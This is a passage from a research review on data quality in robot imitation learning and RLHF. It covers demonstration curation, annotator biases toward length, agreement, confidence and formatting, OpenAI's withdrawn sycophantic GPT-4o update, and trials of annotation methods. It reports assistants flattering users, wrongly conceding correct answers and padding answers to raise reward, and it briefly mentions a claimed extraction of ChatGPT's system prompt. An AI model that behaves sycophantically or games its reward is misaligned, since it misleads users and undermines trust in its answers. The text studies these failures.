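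Bedi's second audit used a more realistic simulator and found a flaw in how researchers test these scores. Damaged runs lasted 500 steps, because the arm carried on with an empty gripper until time ran out, while clean runs finished after about 325. Five scores separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut all runs to the same length, one of the five fell to 0.44 and another to exactly 0.5, because those two had only reflected the difference in length.

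The same audit found no link between how well a score detected damage and how well the resulting policy worked, but this finding is harder to trust. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean and each selected set contained 60, so at least 73% of each selected set was damaged. Oddly, some of these sets produced policies with a 90% success rate, while training on the full set, which was 80% damaged, gave 3.3%.

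### Curation of ordinary human variation

Deliberate damage is a poor guide to the differences between real operators, just as random flips are a poor guide to the mistakes of annotators. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, therefore used the mixed-skill demonstrations from robomimic as they were. They kept a quarter, half or three quarters of the 300 demonstrations according to various scores, and compared the resulting policies with policies trained on a random selection of the same size and on all the data. For the square-nut task, the success rates included these:

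| Demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | Highest influence | Most varied paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| All 300 | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |

Training on the 150 shortest demonstrations, or the 150 with the least jerky movements, gave a statistically significant gain over training on 150 chosen at random. But after correction for the number of comparisons, no selected set did significantly better than all 300, either on the nut task or on an easier one in which the arm moves a can. A useful gain is still possible, since the best result on the nut task was 82.4%, and its advantage over the full data could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to +6 points.

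In the row for 75 demonstrations, the shortest 75 included 60 from the more skilled operators and only three from the less skilled ones, yet they trained a policy no better than 75 random ones did. This is possibly because the skilled demonstrations were faster and so contained fewer steps to learn from, about 160 each compared with 270 on average. They may also have shown fewer recoveries. Selecting for varied paths alone did far worse than random selection. The score used for this, which Xu and colleagues adapted from an earlier method, picked 51 demonstrations from the less skilled operators and two from the more skilled.

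One published quality score turned out to be little more than a measure of length. It adds up the strength of all the frequencies in the recorded positions of the gripper, on the idea that smooth movements contain less high-frequency motion. By a standard identity, that sum equals

$$W = T^2 \times \text{average squared distance from the origin}$$

where *T* is the number of recorded positions. Putting the positions in random order would not change *W*, so it cannot measure smoothness. On the nut task, it ranked demonstrations almost exactly as length did, with a correlation of 0.999.

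The evaluation method could also reverse a result. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several points in training, with 50 trials each, and reported the best score. By that measure, training on only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version of the same policies, with 200 trials and a common random seed, and success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the selection. A second type of policy showed the same reversal. In 50 trials, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time can easily score 74% or 86%, so the highest of several such scores tends to overstate its success rate. Xu and colleagues changed all three features of the evaluation at once, so they can't tell which one mattered most.

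The reason Demo-SCORE gained so much and these selections so little is unclear. Both started from a success rate of about 80% on the nut task, so they had the same room for improvement. *CuraEval* did not test Demo-SCORE, but its influence score also used the robot's successes and failures, and the top of the plausible range for that score's gain was about 6 points. Differences in the data probably explain much of the gap. Demo-SCORE could remove whole strategies that didn't suit the robot, whereas the robomimic operators differed more in degree than in strategy. The influence score was also unstable, since three versions from separately trained policies agreed only weakly on which demonstrations were best.

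### Demonstrations that show recovery

Removing every imperfect demonstration can make compounding error worse, because an operator who never strays from the ideal path gives the robot no example of how to get back to it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error from ordinary copying grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, rather than exponentially, if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the path and the demonstrator steers back after a disturbance.

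Operators' mistakes are a poor source of this spread, because the robot will learn the mistakes too. If a clumsy operator drifts three centimetres to the left and then returns, the record contains both movements and the robot learns both. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) separates the error from the correction. While a person operates the robot, a computer adds small random disturbances to the commands the robot carries out, but the training data keeps only the person's commands. When a disturbance pushes the arm left, the person steers it back, and the robot learns to steer right whenever it is too far left.

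Noise can help a robot learn when it varies the situations in the demonstrations without making the recorded actions wrong. DAgger also adds situations the demonstrations missed, by asking the demonstrator what to do where the trained robot made mistakes, but letting a car or a surgical robot make those mistakes can be dangerous. *DART* adds disturbances during the demonstrations instead, and the person stays in control throughout. The disturbances have to be about as large as the errors the trained robot will make. If they are too small, the robot will still reach situations the demonstrations don't cover, and if they are too large, the person may be unable to do the task.

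Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of situations in a policy's training data. They recommend it for the last stage of training, when the aim is to do one task reliably, and advise against using it earlier, when more varied demonstrations may help.

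## Shared annotator biases in deployed chat assistants

Robot operators usually differ in their habits, so a developer can drop the demonstrations that teach a bad one. This doesn't work when everyone shares the same bias. People who compare chat answers may all slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, are long or sound confident. Whether a slight preference becomes a strong habit in the trained assistant depends on how the reward model learns it and on how strongly the developer then optimizes for the reward model's scores. The evidence is clearest for length, which a computer can count.

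### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. Only one of their three datasets, WebGPT, has labels from human annotators. The labels in Stack come from readers' votes on technical answers, and those in RLCD come from a language model that wrote one answer intended to be good and one intended to be bad.

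| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted answers into narrow bands of length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the model's higher reward came from writing longer answers. The 2% is uncertain because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. But the share was still only 15% in a second run, where a stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter.

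WebGPT had the weakest leaning in its labels and the largest growth in length. The likely reason is that its reward model had learned little else. It picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% that anyone could get by always picking the longer one. On most training pairs it was close to undecided, and where it was confident, rightly or wrongly, it mostly followed length. The strength of the habit therefore depended on how hard the answers' other merits were to learn, and not only on how far the annotators leaned. (Stack's answers were also near the length limit already, so they had less room to grow.)

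Singhal and colleagues then changed one stage of training at a time. Changes to PPO, such as the stronger penalty, usually shortened the answers, but the answers were always longer than before training. Changing the preference data could shorten them further. After the researchers removed pairs from Stack until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged only 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred them to those of the ordinary PPO model 57% of the time. Balancing the data in the same way left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the reward still rose strongly with length.

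Some of the extra length may improve the answers. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Length alone doesn't explain this preference, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discourages padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

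### Agreement with the user

Agreement with users is harder to study because assistants are often right to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found unwarranted agreement in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user questioned its answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human labels encourage sycophancy. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from those features. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently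 among the most influential features, but truthfulness also helped.

In theory, strong optimization can turn an even smaller shared bias into a large change in behaviour. In practice, the results were more mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong answers less often. The reward model's effect therefore depended on the optimizer and the starting model. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

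In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It may have penalised the bare corrections for giving no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were probably misled rather than flattered, because they did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up.

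Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether annotators favour answers that agree with the user when agreement does harm. An AI grader rated how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts) and Community Alignment (which recruited annotators in five countries).

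| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gaps are "agreed more" minus "agreed less", in percentage points. In HH-RLHF, the leaning toward agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. In Chatbot Arena, the reverse was true. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy will be greater when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer answers that share it. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets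 in many ways. For example, it usually compares answers from two different models, and the better model might also be the more agreeable one.

Even when annotators are right to favour agreement, their labels can cause harm if a reward model learns from valid claims that agreement is good and applies this to invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the human labels. They did train a small Llama model with AI judges. For each of 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The models whose judges emphasised the 20 values agreed inappropriately more often, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0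 after 1,000.

The paired runs differed only in the judge's instructions, so the difference in their results is good evidence that training can build up a bias in the judge. The effect was small (39.9% against 36.9%) but was still growing when training stopped. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

AI judges may also be more biased than people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to be more flattering but otherwise as similar as possible. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models scored it higher about as often, but large language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

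### Confident and heavily formatted answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of certainty and doubt in four public comparison datasets. Annotators disliked doubt but did not favour certainty. They chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones, which used phrases like "I'm certain", and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones.

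A reward model trained on those datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain answer should therefore beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time, far more often than the labels support. However, Zhou and colleagues scored only the opening words of answers, such as "I think it's", and a reward model may treat these fragments differently from complete answers.

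Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after RLHF. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. A version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations still produced more expressions of doubt, which suggests that the change came with RLHF. Nothing connects this change to the annotators of the four public datasets, though. The annotators may also have had good reason to dislike doubt. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Confidence was a useful clue to correctness, as in the worked example with 1,000 pairs, and it misleads only when a confident answer is wrong or a hedged one is right.

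*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence more cleanly by attaching either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer. Every reward model it tested favoured the high-confidence version, some much more than others.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both people and GPT-4 favor answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time. When they rewrote answers to differ in little besides formatting, preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. People who saw the rewritten pairs chose the list about as often, so the models don't seem to have amplified the human preference. The training data figure was probably lower because the original answers also differed in other ways.

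Jargon is a better example of amplification. Answers with jargon won only 54.4% of the time in the training data. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models favoured jargon much more often than people did and contradicted the human majority in over half of the cases. The same was true of vague answers. These figures are based on 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments per pair, and they describe reward models rather than the assistants that developers train with them.

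### Where reward models resist their labels

Reward models can also be less biased than their labels, or unlearn a bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score. Training raised the estimate for harmlessness, which the developers wanted, from −0.85 to +2.09, and lowered the estimate for eloquence, a stylistic feature, from 1.40 to 0.81.

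After training, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. This includes 8% of pairs that the earlier version had ranked as the annotators did. Much of the resistance may be justified. When GPT-4 Turbo rated one answer better than the other, it agreed with the annotator in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had also agreed with the annotator, but in only 34% of those where both had disagreed. If about 24% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, as a rough estimate based on researchers' judgments implied, a perfect reward model would resist nearly as many labels as this one did. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the reward model could also reflect a shared bias.

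Revel and colleagues reworded a sample of answers without changing their meaning. The odds of a new ranking error rose by 12 to 13% when the rewording made the preferred answer less positive in tone or the rejected answer more positive.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

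OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that training combines several reward signals with different weights. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

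A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 3 points above the honest one. If the ratings get 10% of the weight in the total reward and the main signal gets the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.6 points. If the ratings get 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so optimization favors it even though neither signal has become more biased.

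OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal the problems with using those ratings as a reward. OpenAI concluded that it should test for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

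The episode shows that the update as a whole made the assistant more sycophantic, but not how much the ratings contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and found suspicious differences between the versions from before and after the withdrawal. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery the night before it began the withdrawal, so those differences may have been part of the fix.

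Memory is a plausible cause too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase required no new training, so a company that added memory and new feedback together could easily attribute the memory's effect to the feedback. But preference training may have made the models so responsive to a profile.

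To trace a model's habit to its annotators, researchers need two training runs that differ only in the labels. Singhal and colleagues made this comparison by balancing the lengths in the Stack dataset. For sycophancy, the closest equivalent is the paired runs with AI judges. Shapira and colleagues found that a model was more sycophantic after PPO than before it, but that difference reflects the whole preference stage and can't be attributed to the annotators' bias alone.

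### Modelling what annotators cannot judge

A training method could account for annotators preferring a false answer because they can't check it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match her true preference, given what she knows and how well she can judge. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

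A simple version of the method would use the formula for random flips with a different error rate for each kind of question. For questions where a confident tone misleads annotators most of the time, the method would have to count their choices as evidence for the answer they rejected.

The rates are hard to know. An annotator who wants agreement and one who is misled by it make the same choices, so a developer can't work out from the comparisons which labels to discount. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same problem for demonstrations. The developer needs another source of information, such as experts who check a sample of the answers.

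## Trials of ways to collect more reliable data

Besides having experts check a sample of answers, developers can change what instructions annotators get, who the annotators are, how many judge each pair, and what answers the form allows. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), existing training pipelines make these choices in very different ways, often without giving reasons. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

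Many trials of changes to data collection measured only whether annotators agreed more. Annotators can agree because they share a bias, so the more useful trials also trained a model on the labels.

### Clearer instructions

For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three hired experts judge each AI answer about an image. In pilot rounds, some experts marked answers down over details they couldn't verify from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then revised the instructions, asking experts to look only for major errors and omissions and describing what these were. After the change, all three experts agreed on the correctness of 75% of answers, up from 61%. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

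If independent mistakes caused all the disagreement about correctness, each expert's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%. But the experts may instead have become more lenient. Three people who each accept 85% of answers at random will all agree 62% of the time, and this rises to 73% if they each accept 90%. Yasunaga and colleagues measured agreement and didn't train a system on the labels, so their figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

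### Training annotators to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose between clips of behaviour the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. Most algorithms that learn from such clips assume that people prefer the one with the higher partial return, which is the total reward in the clip. People may instead judge the quality of the decisions, which corresponds to regret, or how much the moves in a clip give up compared with the best possible moves.

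In the study's main game, a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose clip A shows three moves away from the goal that pick up a coin, and clip B shows three moves straight towards the goal. A has the higher partial return, −2 against −3. But A has a regret of 5, because the vehicle loses 3 points moving away and will lose 3 more coming back, and gains only 1 from the coin. B has a regret of 0. Someone who judges the decisions will choose B, and an algorithm that assumes she compared partial returns will infer that she dislikes coins.

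Participants first learned the scoring. Some then saw each clip's partial return or regret, some learned to calculate it, and some only got a different question. That question was which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret), instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The first test had about 40 people per group, and the others had 9 or 10.

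| Change | Intended basis for choices | Choices fit it better | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then use a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
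| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

In two cases, the fit between people's choices and the assumed model did not improve together with the learned reward. Teaching people about partial return made their choices fit the model better but made the learned reward worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying the reward from such choices. Teaching people about regret improved the learned reward but didn't change choices in a new game, probably because the calculation tired people out. In another version of the game, a question meant to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards regret instead.

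One objection is that these methods change what the labels measure. In the new game, the regret model fitted the choices of people without special training better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained to use it. Training people to use partial return therefore replaces their usual way of judging with one that suits the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that people still want the same things and only express them differently. They could check this in the game because they had taught everyone the scoring. Chat answers have no known scoring, so a developer can't tell whether a new question helped people express the same values more clearly or made them apply different ones. A question about immediate outcomes, for instance, might favour answers that are pleasant to read over answers that turn out to be useful.

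Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that comparisons are more like survey answers than direct observations of stable preferences. They suggest asking people more than one question and keeping the answers separate. An algorithm can learn from answers about partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from answers about regret that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Screening annotators and watching them read

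Screening is harder for preferences than for tasks with right answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons: there is often no true label to check against, and the trained model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's effort.

Developers can mix in test questions whose answers they think they know. Suppose there are 20, and an annotator passes with at most four mistakes. Someone who errs 10% of the time passes with 96% probability, and someone who errs 30% of the time still passes with 24% probability. The test also selects people who agree with whoever wrote the answers, even when those answers are wrong. Screening for consistency has a similar drawback, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can shift the majority's verdicts.

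Another option is to record how annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and had people reveal it with the mouse. Three people judged each pair. All participants had approval ratings of at least 95% on the recruitment site, but their choices matched the original labels only 59% of the time.

Participants who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The share of words read was nearly the same, at 58% for pairs who agreed and 57% for pairs who disagreed.

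These results are a weak basis for removing annotators. de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast readers as possibly careless, which may catch someone who clicks without reading. But within the ordinary range of reading speeds, faster reading was associated with more agreement, perhaps because easy pairs take less time. A developer who removed slow or hesitant annotators might mostly lose honest judgments on hard pairs.

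More worryingly, most participants skipped more and more words towards the end of an answer, especially the one they rejected. If an answer's last paragraph contains an invented fact, all three annotators may miss it and agree. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts, but they didn't test this or train a model on the labels.

### Several annotators per pair

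If three annotators each err independently 25% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3(0.25)^2(0.75) + (0.25)^3 = 0.156$$

With five annotators, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. The table compares this with two kinds of shared error. In the middle column, all annotators are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and each errs independently on one in six of the rest, so each person's overall error rate is again 25%. The last column covers only pairs like the 60 in the earlier example, where a confident tone misleads each annotator five times in six.

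| Annotators per pair | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Pairs with a misleading tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 83% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 16.7% | 93% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 13.2% | 96% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Voting can't remove the shared 10%, and it makes the labels worse where most people are misled. Keeping only unanimous pairs doesn't solve the problem either. In the middle column's case, three annotators are unanimous on 62.5% of pairs, including every pair that all three get wrong. Filtering therefore raises the share of pairs that all three get wrong from 10% to 16%.

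*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking one annotator several times as equivalent to asking several annotators. This is true if the annotator's errors are independent each time, but someone misled by a confident tone once will probably be misled by it again. Repeating items can reveal inconsistent judgments, as in the small retest study, but an annotator may also give the same wrong answer each time.

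Annotators' habits also affect how many raters a reliable test needs. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how each rater behaves across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on another dataset. These figures are for evaluating systems, not training them.

Developers can make voting cheaper by stopping early. If the first two of three annotators agree, the third can't change the result, so skipping the third label in those cases saves about a fifth of the labels at an error rate of 25%. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a policy for pruning repeat labels that cut costs by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority's verdicts, including any that were wrong.

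### Repeat labels or new pairs

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels and annotators err at random 25% of the time. By the earlier rule for random flips, each label is worth a quarter of a clean one, so labelling 3,000 pairs once is worth 750 clean labels. Labelling 1,000 pairs three times and taking the majority is worth only about 470, because the vote lowers the error rate but leaves a third as many pairs. Under this rule, labelling new pairs is better than relabelling old ones at any error rate below one half.

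That calculation assumes new pairs are free. If finding a prompt and producing two answers costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label, three votes per pair are the better use of the money at this error rate. Repeated labels also make sense when few suitable pairs exist, or when developers need a small, accurate set for testing.

Direct tests of whether to label examples more than once have had mixed results. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found, in theory and in experiments, that labelling many examples once is better if examples are cheap and annotators are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) trained classifiers on data from a wall-following robot, with simulated annotators. Allowing repeat labels gave equal or better accuracy than labelling only new examples, and repeats appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

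The results probably differ because *ActiveLab* chose which examples to relabel. A second opinion is more useful on a suspicious label than on a random one, so *ActiveLab*'s result doesn't support collecting three votes on every pair. Both studies trained classifiers, not chat assistants. For comparisons, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions, a large enough budget can favour labelling new items over relabelling old ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowdworkers to evaluate explanations of what parts of a neural network do, found that one or two raters per item were best for most budgets.

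New pairs help only if their labels are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set, and its reward model hardly improved. But a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 carefully selected and checked pairs beat the best earlier open model with 70 billion.

Developers also have to choose which pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, on a limited budget, labeling pairs that the current model scores almost equally gives better results than labeling other pairs. Its labels came from a simulated annotator, and it counted every pair as equally difficult to label, whereas people find close pairs harder.

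Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached the opposite conclusion using human labels from HH-RLHF. They scored the pairs with a reward model and had GPT-4 relabel a sample of 512. GPT-4 matched the human label about 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the widest score gaps, and less often on closer pairs. Training only on pairs with wide gaps improved both the reward models and the chat models trained with them, though GPT-4 also judged the chat models. Inaccurate labels may therefore turn close pairs from the most informative data into the least useful.

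Lin and colleagues reject repeat labels as too expensive. A developer would need up to 97 labels for a single pair of answers to estimate the share of people who prefer one of them, within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence. But a reward model doesn't need such a precise estimate for each pair, because it learns from many similar pairs.

### Ratings, ties and strength of preference

An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found that people's reported preferences often depend on how they are asked. It collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, comparisons between the same answers. The two formats gave different results in 59% of 500 cases judged by people. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format but not the other. The preference reversed in only 14% of all cases, but that is about a third of the cases in which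 both formats produced a winner.

Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 label data as ratings and as comparisons, trained a reward model on each, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained version gained 11.2 percentage points over the starting model and the rating-trained version gained 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained version gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained version gained 5. Each version beat the other when the test used the format it was trained on, so testing in only one format could have been misleading about which was better.

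Ties raise a similar problem. Buyl and colleagues note that datasets of human comparisons seldom let annotators say they are indifferent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for differences. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or could say that neither response was valid. In 22% of the pairs, the average still rounded to zero, the midpoint of the scale, because the annotators disagreed. Leaving out the tie option had apparently turned some ties into disagreements. With only one annotator per pair, these ties would have looked like ordinary preferences.

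The same dataset shows how processing can raise agreement without anyone judging better. Agreement (κ) was 0.489 for the raw answers. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised κ to 0.843. Dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the most similar answers would raise agreement even if people had pressed buttons at random.

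Asking annotators how strongly they preferred one response to another improved the reward model under only one of the two training methods that used this information. Without it, the model scored 91.5 on RewardBench. The first method required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, and its model also scored 91.5. The second gave a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, and its model scored 92.7.

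*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compared three signs of a strong preference on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. The method ranks pairs by strength of preference and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in the same order. It uses only the order because one annotator's quick decision may take as long as another's slow one.

| Sign of a strong preference | Effect on RewardBench 2 |
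|---|---|
| More of the four annotators agree | +3.0 points |
| The annotator says the preference is clear, not slight | +0.6 points, not significant |
| The annotator answers quickly | No benefit |

The reward model trained with agreement as the signal matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving doesn't cover the cost of collecting four labels per pair, so it only helps developers who already have those labels. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't train chat models with these rewards.

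Response time may be more useful when the task is simpler. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that combining response times with choices clearly beat using choices alone on tests of image preferences. MultiPref's annotators had to give reasons and judge separate qualities as well as choose, so their times reflected much more than how easily they chose.

### Written criteria

Another way to reduce confusion about what "better" means is to state the criterion before anyone chooses. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators first wrote several criteria for each prompt. Three people then judged each pair by a given criterion, with ties allowed. The researchers discarded more than a third of the data, first 23% for invalid criteria and then another 15% for conflicting judgments. The remaining 3,725 pairs became a test for reward models that handle text, images,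 video and sound.

The high share of invalid criteria suggests that usable criteria are hard to write, even for the three doctoral students who did the work. Jin and colleagues had no comparison group that judged without criteria, so readers can't tell from the discard rates whether criteria reduced disagreement. Dropping the conflicting cases also guarantees that the rest look consistent.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and got the best results from AI-generated data with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, and the result may not carry over to human annotators. Separate scores also leave the developer to decide how much each quality counts. If one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, annotators can agree on both scores,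 and the developer's weights then determine which answer the system learns to prefer.

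## Tests of cleaning data and correcting for noise after collection

Many developers train on comparisons that somebody else collected, so they can't rewrite the instructions or choose other annotators. They can still act on labels that look wrong, in three ways:

1. Find suspect labels, for example by asking other models which answer is better, and remove those pairs.
2. Find suspect labels in the same way, but reverse them, so that the recorded loser becomes the winner.
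3. Keep every label, and change the training loss so that wrong labels do less damage.

Removal and reversal depend on knowing which labels are wrong, while the simplest changes to the loss depend only on knowing how many are.

Reversing flagged labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose a program flags 100 labels and 60 are wrong. If they are kept, they push training towards the wrong answers by 60 to 40. Removing them ends that push, and reversing them turns it into a 60 to 40 push towards the right answers. If only 40 are wrong, the labels are useful on balance, so removing them loses that benefit and reversing them makes them harmful.

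### Removing labels or reversing them

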